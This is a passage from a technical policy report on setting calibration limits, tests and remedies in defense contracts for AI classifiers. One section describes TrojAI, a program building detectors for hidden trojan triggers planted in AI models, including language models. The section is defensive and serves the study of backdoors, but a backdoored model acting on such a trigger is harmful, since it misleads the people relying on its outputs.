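The contract should therefore fix the case mix within each cell, including the shares of long-range, hidden and cluttered views, and the government should choose the images. Hard cases also need protection because, according to the guidebook, optimizing a machine learning system's average behavior can make its outlier behavior worse. A developer who works toward an average may damage performance on rare cases as well as neglect them. The guidebook also says that the relative importance of typical and outlier behavior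 depends on the mission, so the program office has to decide which hard cases to include.

### Minimum accuracy and discrimination

An accuracy minimum alone does not prevent a developer from reporting the same confidence score with every label. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of images can report 0.90 every time and meet both the accuracy minimum and the calibration limit, but its scores would not help an operator decide which labels to recheck.

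The contract therefore also needs a minimum for discrimination, which can be measured by the area under the ROC curve. For confidence scores, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A classifier that always reports 0.90 gets 0.5, and one that scores every correct label above every incorrect label gets 1.

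Standard methods for improving calibration can also reduce discrimination. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that label smoothing and mixup, which trains a network on blended images, reduced overall ECE but made the scores of right and wrong labels overlap more. The paper also shows that calibration and discrimination can improve together, so a contract can reasonably require both.

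An accuracy minimum is still necessary. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that simplify a large collection of decision trees into a model that people can read. One method, DFT, had a mean confidence of 0.723 and an accuracy of 0.717. The paper's own method had a mean confidence of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.861. DFT would pass a limit of 0.02 on the overall calibration gap, while the paper's method would fail it despite being right 14 percentage points more often. With a minimum accuracy of 0.80, DFT would fail too.

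Bidders need to know the discrimination minimum early because recalibration may not be enough to meet it. *Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) notes that scaling with a single temperature does not change the ranking of cases by confidence. This is strictly true only for two classes, but there is still no reason to expect much improvement with more classes. A contractor who falls short will probably have to build a better classifier.

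### Which measures favor honest scores

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the problem. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probability of each outcome gets the lowest expected error by reporting it. A useful measure must also be complete, meaning the error of correct probabilities shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, and sound, meaning the error of wrong ones does not.

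ECE is not truthful, because a developer can improve it by discarding information. The perfectly calibrated classifier in the earlier example, with 1,000 scores near 0.90 in ten bins, has an expected ECE of about 0.024 and usually fails a limit of 0.02. If the developer replaces every score with 0.90, the expected ECE falls to about 0.008 and the classifier passes more than 95 percent of the time.

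Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that this strategy works against all the calibration measures known before theirs. Whatever the outcomes, replacing every score with the average score never increases the measured error. They then present a truthful alternative for two-class problems, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB):

1. Choose a boundary between 0 and 1 and divide the cases into those with scores below it and the rest.
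2. In each group, add up the differences between score and outcome (1 or 0), and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by *N*², where *N* is the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

If *p* is the true probability for each case, then

expected ATB = ATB calculated with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes + (1 / *N*²) × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is zero for honest scores, and the developer cannot change the second. Unlike ATB, the usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so a developer can reduce the effect of chance by moving scores into larger bins.

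Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the approach to class-wise error. Top-label error needs an extra correction because a developer can also change which label ranks first. They add the share of wrong labels divided by *N*, a term that approaches zero as the test grows. In their experiments with versions of one image network, changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relationship between the usual top-label error and accuracy, while the truthful measures kept the same trend. Their proof allows bins that depend on the scores but not on the outcomes, so it does not cover the sweep method described earlier, which uses accuracy to choose the number of bins.

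A truthful measure can still favor a useless classifier. If the two tank classifiers used earlier to compare error measures are tested on 1,000 images drawn at random from a population in which half show tanks, the expected ATB is 0.00025 for A, which always reports 0.50, and about 0.0012 for B, which is informative but overconfident. Recalibrating B lowers its expected ATB to 0.00009, so calibrated, informative scores do best. But if the test set is built to contain exactly 500 tanks, A's ATB is always zero. The guarantee assumes independent outcomes, and outcomes are not independent when the class mix is fixed or when several frames come from the same track. Contracts that use ATB therefore still need minimums for accuracy and discrimination.

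Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, are truthful for each case separately, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that they are not complete. The recalibrated version of B has a Brier score of about 0.09 no matter how many images the tester uses.

The table shows whether misreporting can lower the expected error. Smooth calibration error is similar to ECE but has no bins. Its subsampled version averages smooth calibration error over random subsets of the cases.

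| Measure | On a sealed test set | When outcomes arrive between forecasts | Close to zero for correct probabilities, given enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | Yes, sometimes to zero | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes, by a limited factor | Yes, sometimes to zero | Yes |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes, by a limited factor | Yes, by a limited factor | Yes |
| ATB | No | Yes | Yes |
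| Brier score and log loss | No | No | No |

These results concern the expected error, but a contractor cares about the chance of passing. Under the upper-bound rule with 223 images and a tolerance of 0.05 for overconfidence only, a perfectly calibrated product passes 80 percent of the time. Lowering every score by 0.02 raises that to 97 percent. With a two-sided limit, which requires 309 images, the same change reduces the chance of passing from 80 to about 54 percent. A two-sided limit on the gap in a fixed confidence band therefore discourages lowering the scores. Averaging the scores within the band does not help the contractor pass this test either, because the mean score stays the same.

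### Forecasts in sequence and a fixed test set

Much of this theory concerns sequential forecasting, in which the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Haghtalab and colleagues use an example with events in groups of three: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1, and has some calibration error because the tosses rarely split evenly. A strategic forecaster reports 0.5 for the toss, sees the result, and then reports 0.5 again for whichever of the other two events has the opposite outcome. Exactly half of the events forecast at 0.5 then happen, and the ECE is zero.

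*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound calibration measure can remove this incentive entirely, even when outcomes are independent. It also shows how to make the incentive extremely small by subtracting an allowance for chance from a suitable calibration measure and adding a small squared-error term.

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study measures that limit the losses of anyone who acts on the forecasts. They show that a forecaster can lower one such measure, U-Calibration, by exaggerating uncertainty. In the sequential setting, no complete measure of this kind can be truthful in general, but the conflict between completeness and truthfulness largely disappears if small random changes affect the true probabilities. Their alternative, step calibration error,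 is the running-total measure that Lane describes, but not divided by the number of cases. Averaging it over random subsets of the forecasts makes it approximately truthful under these random changes.

In a sealed acceptance test, the software scores every image before anyone releases the true identities, so it cannot use later scores to make up for earlier errors. The impossibility results for sequential forecasting therefore do not apply, and ATB is an example of what is possible. Those results become relevant if the government combines results from several tests or pays for a fielded system according to a running calibration figure.

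Suppose a fielded system makes 1,000 detections in its first quarter with a mean confidence of 0.90, and 870 are right. The contractor could lower mean confidence to 0.84 the next quarter while accuracy stays at 0.87. If both quarters have the same number of detections, the running gap between mean confidence and accuracy would be zero, even though the scores were too high in the first quarter and too low in the second. A contract that ties payments to this gap should measure it separately for each period so that one period can't offset another.

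## Contracts and rules that already set limits on probability error

Government buyers and regulators have for years set numerical standards for probabilities in areas such as forecasts, bank loans and voice recordings. Few of these standards limit the calibration gap itself, and the consequences of missing them vary widely.

### Forecasts scored against a benchmark

The clearest precedent in national security concerns human judgment. In June 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, asked for methods to combine many people's judgments into one probability. A typical question was whether a particular country would default on its debt. The solicitation, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), scored forecasts of yes-or-no events by their mean quadratic score, a form of the Brier score. Each team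 had to beat the unweighted average forecast of a separate group the government recruited. The required improvement was 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and at least 50 percent in the fourth. If the benchmark group scored 0.20, a team needed 0.16 or lower in the first year and 0.10 or lower in the third.

A relative target suits a buyer who doesn't know how hard the test will be. In a quiet year, when most governments stay in power and most borrowers pay, a low Brier score is easy to get, but the benchmark's score falls too, which lowers the score needed to meet the target.

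Under the solicitation, IARPA also chose about 100 questions a year and gave every team the same ones. It scored each forecast from the day the team received the question until the forecast expired, so a correct answer at the last moment could not make up for weeks of wrong ones. The milestones made no allowance for chance. Funding ran one year at a time, and the three option years were at the government's sole discretion, depending on performance, budgets and priorities. A team that missed its target therefore risked losing its funding, but was not certain to.

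One of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, far exceeded the targets. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a 60 percent improvement over the official control group in the first year and 78 percent in the second. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the lead after two years at about 70 percent, more than the other four teams' improvements combined.

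Part of this success came from recalibration. The team's algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then made some combined probabilities more extreme, for example by raising 70 percent to 90 percent. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes the contest as a race to move probabilities toward 0 or 1 without incurring the steep penalties for confident errors. In a hypothetical case where events forecast at 0.70 happen 90 percent of the time, the Brier score is 0.13. Reporting 0.90 instead lowers it to 0.09, a 31 percent improvement that would meet the first-year target without better information about any event.

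The same target can also let an overconfident system pass. In the earlier comparison of tank classifiers, the near-certain version of B has a Brier score 60 percent lower than A, which always reports 0.50, so this version of B would meet every numerical milestone in the ACE solicitation. A program office that copies the ACE formula still needs a limit on the calibration gap.

ACE also set targets for user comprehension, which a military buyer could copy more directly. Representative users had to average 85 percent in the second year and 95 percent in the third on a test of whether they interpreted the system's outputs correctly. This matters because even a well-calibrated probability of 0.70 does harm if operators read it as near certainty.

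Another IARPA-funded project, EMBERS, used software to forecast civil unrest in Latin America from news and other open sources. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) describes the Brier score as the test of the system's probabilities. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), the resulting probability measure, for which higher is better, ranges from 0.66 to 0.94 between countries, so an analyst responsible for one country would learn little from the average.

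### A numerical limit on a classifier

The public case closest to a calibration limit on a classifier is TrojAI, a program that the Army Research Office and IARPA opened to proposals in 2019. Its detectors examine a trained AI model and estimate the probability that someone has planted a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, and the success criterion for the first round was a log loss below 0.3465.

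That number is half the log loss of a detector that always answers 0.50. A detector that always gave the true answer a probability of 0.71 would pass, and one that always gave it 0.70 would fail. Tank classifier B is overconfident by five points but would just pass, with a log loss of 0.3457. Classifier A and the near-certain version of B would fail by a wide margin. A detector can therefore meet the limit with a moderate calibration gap, but not with extreme false certainty.

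Five submissions from four teams met the limit on NIST's hidden test models. NIST then ran these submissions on another set of held-out models and published the results in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). The upper ends in the table are correct only if the interval figures in the notice are half-widths.

| Submission | Log loss on held-out models | Upper end of 95% interval | Area under the ROC curve |
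|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, July 24 | 0.225 | 0.323 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, July 27 | 0.233 | 0.317 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.398 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.523 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.541 | 0.895 |

Three submissions stayed below 0.3465 and two did not. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. Under the upper-bound rule recommended earlier for acceptance decisions, Perspecta's submission would also have failed, and only IceTorch would have passed. The intervals are also wide enough that the two outright failures could be due to chance. Repeated testing may have contributed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and improve their results on the hidden test set by trial and error. NIST kept the held-out models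 partly to detect this.

The program later replaced log loss with the area under the ROC curve as its main measure, because it wanted to know whether detectors could tell trojaned models from clean ones. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors were reasonably accurate but poorly calibrated, and the teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities. They soon learned to clip these, which means replacing any score above a cap, such as 0.95, with the cap, so that the log loss on a wrong answer is at most 3.0. Clipping can legitimately improve calibration. If a detector is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 1.0, a cap of 0.90 makes those scores calibrated.

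That was a reasonable choice for a research program, but it removed any pressure to report true probabilities. Results in the final report for one family of detectors show how little the new measure reflects the accuracy of those probabilities. The area was 0.95 in both a round on language models and a later one on reinforcement learning, but the log loss was 0.09 in the first and 0.23 in the second. In a round on malware classifiers, the area was 0.72, clearly better than chance, but the log loss was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 that a detector would get by answering 0.50 every time.

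TrojAI is not a close precedent for a weapons contract because its limit governed progress in a public challenge, not acceptance of a delivery, and its detectors classify AI models rather than images or signals. A search of public defense documents found no solicitation or contract with a numerical limit on ECE, class-wise error or the Brier score for an image or signal classifier. Such clauses may exist in classified specifications or unpublished contract attachments.

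### Two DARPA programs with confidence in their names

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programs whose titles suggest a calibration requirement. The solicitation for the first, *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (2018), sought software that would give findings in social and behavioral science a "confidence score" for how likely each was to hold up if somebody repeated the study or reanalyzed its data. Human experts would score the findings first. Other teams would then check at least 200 in each 18-month phase, and the experts' scores had to be at least 80 percent accurate against the results. The software's scores had to overlap with those of the best expert method by 75, 85 and 95 percent in successive rounds.

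Neither target limits calibration error. The solicitation doesn't define accuracy for a score. If it means being on the right side of a threshold, experts who report 0.80 and experts who report 0.99 both pass when 160 of 200 findings turn out as predicted. The overlap target is even weaker, because software that agrees perfectly with the experts will be just as overconfident as they are if findings they score at 0.90 hold up only 70 percent of the time.

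The solicitation is also inconsistent about what the software teams had to achieve. In one place the final target is "95% confidence" in the overlap, and in another it is 95 percent overlap between the two distributions of scores. Software could meet the second target with every score wrong. Suppose the experts score 100 findings at 0.90 and another 100 at 0.30. Software that swaps the two groups' scores produces the same distribution. DARPA left the scale of the scores to a meeting in the first month and the final metrics to discussions after selection. Research programs can work that way because both sides are still learning what is possible. In an acceptance clause, the same gaps would leave the two sides arguing after the test about what the result meant.

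The second program, Enabling Confidence, was closer to military sensing. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts EC AIE opportunity* describes its aim as accurate statistical models of machine learning outputs, so that other software can combine those outputs with reports from different sensors. Existing methods estimated each output's uncertainty but not how errors in several outputs vary together, which fusion software also needs. The summary gives a limit of $1 million per award but no numerical target for the quality of the estimates.

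*Enabling Confidence in AI*, a presentation by the program's manager, Jacobs, calls the "probabilities" from conventional machine learning "notional" because nothing ties them to the true distribution. Its example is a radar tracker that estimates the range and speed of several objects and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The developers compare its output with the true values. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, won an award under the program to detect objects in images and estimate the uncertainty of each detection.

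Range estimates need a different kind of criterion from labels. If a system reports a range with a standard deviation of 10 meters and its errors follow a normal distribution, about 68 percent of them should be smaller than 10 meters. A contract could limit the difference between 68 percent and the observed share. That would be a calibration requirement in the full sense, and it would supplement the limit on label confidence.

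### Default probabilities, grade by grade

European bank supervision comes closer to a cell-by-cell limit than any of these programs. With their supervisor's permission, large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and these estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. A bank sorts its borrowers into rating grades and assigns one default probability to each grade. The European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation requires the bank to regularly compare that probability with the observed default rate in every grade. Each grade therefore works much like a confidence band, and a good result in one grade does not offset a bad result in another.

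The European Central Bank's standard reporting on these models uses the one-sided Jeffreys test. For a grade with *N* borrowers and *D* defaults, the test describes the plausible values of the true default rate with a beta distribution whose parameters are *D* + 0.5 and *N* − *D* + 0.5. The *p*-value is the share of this distribution below the bank's estimate, so a small value suggests that the estimate is too low. If a bank estimates a 1 percent default probability for a grade of 1,000 borrowers and 15 default, the *p*-value is about 0.06. With 16 defaults it is about 0.04, below the customary 5 percent level.

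This is a "no significant gap" rule, so it has the weakness described earlier for small tests. Suppose the bank estimates a default rate of 1 percent and the true rate is 2 percent. At the 5 percent significance level, the test would miss the error only about 15 percent of the time in a grade of 1,000 borrowers, but about two-thirds of the time in a grade of 100. Supervisors can accept this because the comparison is repeated and because a low *p*-value leads to an inquiry rather than determining a purchase. When defaults in a grade fall outside the expected range, the regulation requires the bank to analyze the reasons, and to raise its estimates if defaults stay higher than expected.

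The test is also one-sided because supervisors mainly worry about estimates that are too low. A military buyer may have reason to worry about errors in both directions, since an underconfident classifier can lead operators to recheck labels they could have trusted. The simple test also ignores the correlation between defaults. A recession raises defaults in every grade at once, just as fog affects every image taken on the same morning.

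### The cost of a system's own threshold

NIST's speaker recognition evaluations measure calibration through its effect on decisions. In each trial, a system assesses whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recording is if the voice belongs to that person than if it belongs to someone else.

The 2016 evaluation counted a miss and a false alarm as equally costly and assumed, in one of its two settings, that 1 percent of trials contained the right voice. The odds against a match are then 99 to 1, so a system with calibrated likelihood ratios should accept a match only when the ratio exceeds 99. NIST applied this threshold to every system and calculated

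cost = miss rate + 99 × false alarm rate

It then searched for the threshold that would have given the lowest cost on the same trials. The difference between the two costs is the amount added by poor calibration at that setting.

Suppose a system misses 20 percent of matches at the threshold of 99 and raises false alarms on 0.3 percent of non-matching trials. Its cost is 0.20 + 99 × 0.003 = 0.497. At the best threshold, which is higher, it misses 25 percent and raises false alarms on 0.1 percent, for a cost of 0.349. The system's likelihood ratios are therefore too high, and using them without correction raises the cost by 42 percent.

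This method would help a defense buyer because it needs no bins and separates the sensor's evidence from how common targets are. A user who knows the local share of targets can convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the same correction as the earlier odds formula for a changed class mix. NIST ranks systems but sets no pass mark, so a program office would have to add one. The wording and limit below are made up for illustration.

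> At the threshold implied by the stated costs and target share, the system's cost shall be no more than 10 percent above the lowest cost attainable on the same test set.

This clause also needs a limit on the lowest attainable cost. Without one, a system that rejects every match would pass, because its cost is 1 at its own threshold and no lower at any other. The comparison also covers only the thresholds that the contract names, so scores far from them could be badly wrong without affecting the result.

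### Reliability clauses and what they leave out

Hardware reliability is the best model for the form of an acceptance rule. It is an established field of defense engineering with its own guide, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025). Reliability specifications have long stated a required value, a confidence level and a demonstration test together. The example below is hypothetical.

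> The processor shall have a mean time between failures of at least 100 hours, demonstrated with 80 percent confidence. The Government will operate delivered units under the stated mission profile for a total of 428 hours. The processor passes if no more than two failures occur.

The three numbers depend on each other. If the true mean time between failures is 100 hours and failures occur at a constant rate, the test will produce 4.28 failures on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer, which is the buyer's risk, is 20 percent. A product with a true value of 200 hours passes 64 percent of the time, and one with 300 hours passes 83 percent. Bidders can work this out before they sign, so they know to design well above the minimum. The earlier plan for rare errors, which allows at most one wrong label in 78 images, has the same structure.

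The table compares how each regime treats chance and failure.

| Regime | Limit | Allowance for chance | If the result misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Quadratic score 20 to 50 percent or more below the benchmark | None stated | The government may decline to fund another year |
| TrojAI, first round | Log loss below 0.3465 | Intervals published but not part of the rule | The submission does not meet the success criterion |
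| SCORE | 80 percent accuracy, then up to 95 percent overlap | Unclear | The government may decline to fund the second phase |
| Bank default probabilities | Expected range for each grade | The test looks for evidence that the estimate is too low | The bank explains, and raises estimates if the excess persists |
| Speaker recognition | None | None in the cost comparison | A worse score |
| Hardware reliability | Required value at a stated confidence | The product has to show that it meets the value | Rejection, or repair and a new test, as the contract provides |

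Only the reliability clause puts the burden of proof on the seller, and the upper-bound rule applies the same principle to classifiers. The classifier equivalent of the mission profile, which states the temperatures, vibration and duty cycle of the test, is a table of operating conditions.

Hardware reliability statistics transfer less well to classifiers. Ten processors that run for 43 hours each give roughly the same evidence as one that runs for 430, because separate units fail more or less independently. Ten copies of a classifier make identical errors on identical images, so the extra copies add no evidence. Hardware failures also tend to be obvious, as when a processor stops, whereas a wrong label with a score of 0.95 looks exactly like a correct one.

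The largest difference is that an opponent controls much of the classifier's input. Suppose a classifier outputs "military truck, 0.95" for 950 trucks and 50 decoys in its acceptance test. If the opponent then deploys ten times as many decoys of the same kind, accuracy falls to 66 percent and the calibration gap rises from zero to +0.29. The opponent has no comparably easy way to raise the failure rate of a power supply. A 95 percent confidence level accounts for random sampling error, but not for an opponent deliberately changing the mix of trucks and decoys.

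A reliability clause is therefore a good pattern for the day of delivery, and the bank rule, with its repeated comparisons, is a better one for the years that follow. Unlike a bank, which always finds out who defaulted, a military unit may never learn what it was looking at, so the government would have to budget for finding out what a sample of objects in the field really were.

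## A complete clause, from requirement to remedy

The system, clause, limits and test results in this section are invented, except where the text names a regulation. The system watches roads from a drone with daylight and infrared cameras. When it labels a vehicle "military truck" with a score of 0.90 or higher, the operator sends a second aircraft to follow the vehicle without checking the video again. If the score is below 0.90, the operator looks at the video first.

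### From the decision to the tolerance

Suppose commanders consider a wasted flight four times as bad as a missed truck. Sending the aircraft then makes sense only if more than 80 percent of such labels are right. The program office set the rule at 0.90 to leave a margin, and this margin determines the largest calibration gap the rule can survive. If operators act at a score of *t* and need an accuracy of *a*, then

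largest gap = *t* − *a* = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

With a gap of 0.12, labels scored 0.90 would be right only 78 percent of the time, and operators would do better to ignore them.

The program office chooses a tolerance of 0.05 because 0.10 would leave no room for changes after the test. At 0.10, the accuracy of labels scored 0.90 would fall below 80 percent if military trucks became even slightly rarer on the roads. At 0.05, those labels are right at least 85 percent of the time. By the odds formula for a changed class mix, their accuracy stays above 80 percent until military trucks fall from 50 to about 41 percent of vehicles.

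The calculation can also show that the rule itself is wrong. If a wasted flight were nine times as bad as a missed truck, operators would need 90 percent accuracy and the margin would be zero. No contractor can promise a gap of exactly zero, so the program office would have to raise the acting score, for example to 0.95.

### The clause, element by element

> (a) Requirement. In every cell of the schedule, the calibration gap for vehicles that the system labels "military truck" with a confidence score from 0.90 to 1.00 shall be within the tolerance stated for that cell.

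This sentence covers only the label and confidence band that trigger a flight.

> (b) Measure. The calibration gap is the mean confidence score minus the share of labels that are correct. Version 1.0 of the attached scoring script will calculate every result. If the script differs from this text, the text governs.

The last sentence covers programming errors. If the script rounded scores to one decimal place before sorting them, a score of 0.86 would enter the band as 0.9, and one side might insist that the result stand.

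> (c) Cells. The schedule lists the cells. In all of them, the range is 2 to 5 kilometers, the viewing angle is 15 to 45 degrees below horizontal, the background is farmland or desert, and half the vehicles are military trucks.

| Cell | Camera and light | Share of mission | Detections needed | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Daylight camera, clear day | 70% | 600 | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| B | Infrared camera, clear day | 10% | 600 | −0.05 to +0.05 |
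| C | Infrared camera, clear night | 20% | 600 | −0.05 to +0.05 |

Cell B covers only a tenth of the mission, but it is separate because sunlit ground can be as warm as an engine and operators know which camera they are using. Every cell has the same tolerance because the decision is the same. The tolerance also limits underconfidence because a fusion program receives the scores too. A real schedule would probably divide the cells by range as well.

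> (d) Data. The Government will use images that the Contractor has not seen, from at least six sites and ten days per cell, and will count one detection per track. Before the Government opens the images, the Contractor shall deliver the finished software, including its recalibration settings, and a list of the sites, dates and vehicles in its own data.

Counting one detection per track makes the sampled images closer to independent. A test that only the government runs is compatible with the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The government is rewriting the FAR, and Part 46 of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, lets contracts reserve specialized inspections for the government, including simulated service tests.

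> (e) Decision. A cell with the required number of detections passes if the 95 percent interval around its calibration gap lies entirely within the tolerance. Otherwise, it fails. A cell with fewer detections is undecided, and the Government will collect the remaining detections.

A product whose true gap equals the tolerance has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, so allowing two tests keeps the total risk at about 5 percent. With 600 detections per cell and an accuracy of 0.90, a perfectly calibrated product passes all three cells about 90 percent of the time, and one with a true gap of 0.01 in every cell passes about 74 percent of the time.

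The "undecided" result covers cases such as a trial cut short by rain, where neither side should benefit from the incomplete sample. Because a cell cannot pass early, completing the sample doesn't give a bad product a second chance to pass.

> (f) Backstop. The expected calibration error of the confidence score shall not exceed 0.05 when computed over all labels and scores, using ten equal-width bins and weighting each cell by its share of the mission.

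The cells cover only scores from 0.90 upward, but the fusion program also uses lower scores. With about 6,000 detections spread evenly over the bins, a perfectly calibrated product would have an ECE of roughly 0.016 by chance alone, so a limit of 0.05 is high enough to apply without a statistical interval.

> (g) Floors. In every cell, the system shall:
> - report a label and a score for at least 90 percent of the vehicles present, and for at least 90 percent of partly hidden vehicles;
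> - label at least 40 percent of the military trucks present "military truck" with a score of 0.90 or higher;
> - be right on at least 80 percent of its "military truck" labels scored from 0.90 to 0.95, measured at the lower end of the 95 percent interval; and
> - separate right labels from wrong ones by score with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.75.

The floors on reporting, high-scoring trucks and the ROC curve close the loopholes described earlier.

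The accuracy floor is necessary because the mean gap can be small even when labels near the acting score are wrong too often. Suppose a fifth of the labels in a cell score 0.91 and are right 77 percent of the time, while the rest score 0.97 and are right 98 percent of the time. The mean gap is only 0.02, so the cell passes paragraph (e), but a fifth of its labels are not right often enough to justify a flight.

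> (h) Records. The Contractor shall deliver with the software a report of the calibration gap and number of detections in each cell, measured on the Contractor's own data. The system shall log the time, label, confidence score and software version for every vehicle it detects, including those it does not display. After the test, the Government will give the Contractor the number of detections, mean confidence, accuracy and interval for each cell.

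The contractor's report can save the government from testing a product that is bound to fail. It also fits contractors' existing duties. *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), the standard clause for fixed-price purchases, requires contractors to offer only supplies that have passed the contractor's own inspection and to keep records of the results.

### The verdicts on one set of results

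The table shows an invented test in which bad weather cut the night trial short.

| Cell | Right labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 566 of 600 | 0.950 | 0.943 | +0.007 | −0.012 to +0.025 | Pass |
| B | 500 of 600 | 0.950 | 0.833 | +0.117 | +0.087 to +0.146 | Fail |
| C | 137 of 150 | 0.940 | 0.913 | +0.027 | −0.018 to +0.072 | Undecided |

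Cell A passes because its whole interval is within the tolerance. It also meets every floor.

Cell B fails because its whole interval is above 0.05. Even if accuracy across the cell is still above the 80 percent that justifies a flight, as the contractor might argue, the gap makes flying the wrong choice for half the cell's labels. Of the 300 labels scored from 0.90 to 0.95, only 236, or 79 percent, are right. If a wasted flight counts as a loss of 4 and a missed truck as a loss of 1, acting on these 300 labels gives a total loss of 256, while ignoring them gives 236.

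Cell C's measured gap is well within the tolerance, but 150 detections are too few to rule out a true gap of 0.07, so the government has to collect another 450. If the gap stays at 0.027 over all 600, the upper end of the interval will be about 0.049 and the cell will barely pass.

The government cannot accept the product as delivered, because every cell has to pass, even though the overall result looks good. Weighted by mission share, the mean gap over the three cells is 0.022, and the ECE over all scores is 0.024, less than half the limit.

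### What happens after a failure

> (i) Remedies. If the system fails any part of this clause, the Government may reject it, or accept it at a reduced price for the cells that passed, with confidence scores switched off in the other cells. The Contractor may correct the software once, within 60 days, and have it retested on new images. The Contractor shall pay up to $150,000 of the cost of that retest.

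Under Part 46 of the rewritten FAR, the contracting officer ordinarily must give the contractor a chance to correct the product if the delivery schedule allows. For cell B, recalibration alone would probably not be enough. It would make the scores accurate, but it would lower a typical score from 0.95 to about 0.83, so most labels would drop out of the action band and the system would miss the 40 percent floor. The contractor needs a better classifier for daytime infrared images, and 60 days may be too short to build one.

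Accepting the system for cell A alone would let units use it for 70 percent of the mission. If the contractor cannot correct a serious fault in time, the officer ordinarily has to reject the product, but may accept it for reasons such as urgency or economy. Before accepting it, the officer needs technical advice that the product is safe and will do its job, and the office responsible for the technical requirements has to agree. That advice would be hard to give for this system unless the contractor switched off the scores in cell B. Operators there would still see the labels but would check the video every time.

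Accepting a product with a serious fault also requires a price reduction or some other compensation. Under Part 46, acceptance is conditional if the contractor must fix the fault by a set date, and the government should generally withhold at least the estimated cost of the correction plus profit. If the contract is worth $10 million and retraining for cell B would cost $1.5 million, including profit, the government should withhold at least $1.5 million, even though the cell covers only 10 percent of the mission. Cutting the price but leaving the scores on would be a poor remedy, because operators would still send aircraft after the wrong vehicles.

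If the government rejects the product, it must promptly give its reasons, which it can take from the table of results. Part 46 states that the law may treat a late rejection as acceptance. The contract should therefore state how long the test will take, including time to complete an undecided cell.

### How the rights differ between contract types

For standard defense contracts, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026) has required contracting officers to use the rewritten Part 46 since February 1, 2026. Under the fixed-price inspection clause, the government can test before acceptance, reject or require correction, and charge for a retest after a rejection. Before charging, DoD contracting officers must consider how often and why the contractor has caused retests, and how much it would cost to collect the money. Acceptance is final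 except in cases of latent defects, fraud, or gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A program office that wants rights over calibration after delivery therefore has to write them into the contract. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government usually also pays for the correction.

The government has less control before delivery when it buys a commercial product. Under Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul*, contracting officers should let vendors do their own testing before delivery as far as practicable. They generally cannot demand technical information about commercial software that the vendor does not give to the public. But the model contract terms in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) preserve the government's right to test a product once the vendor offers it for acceptance. The government can run the sealed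 test then, provided the product can export its scores. If the product fails, the government can require repair or replacement at no extra cost. If that does not work, it can seek a lower price.

The codified rule *12.402 Acceptance* says complex commercial products may need other acceptance procedures. The rewritten Part 12 has no matching passage, so a program office should agree on the acceptance test with vendors before it asks for bids.

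The model terms affect the calibration clause in other ways:

- If parts of the contract conflict, the schedule of supplies has the highest priority and the specification the lowest. A vendor's license added as an addendum outranks the specification, so a license that describes scores as "for information only" could override a calibration limit there. The limit should also appear in the schedule.
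- The vendor warrants that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. The description should therefore state that operators will act on scores of 0.90 or higher without checking.
- Any change to the terms needs the written agreement of both sides, so the government cannot tighten the tolerance later on its own.

An other-transaction agreement for a prototype is not a procurement contract, so the FAR and its inspection clauses do not apply automatically, and the two sides negotiate the terms. If the agreement does not cover rejection, retests or price reductions, the government may have little to rely on. The agreement therefore has to contain the whole clause, including the remedies. The government can tie an early payment to delivery of the calibration results and a later one to passing the test. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without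 a new competition, so if the agreement's definition of success leaves out calibration, the system could go into production with miscalibrated scores.

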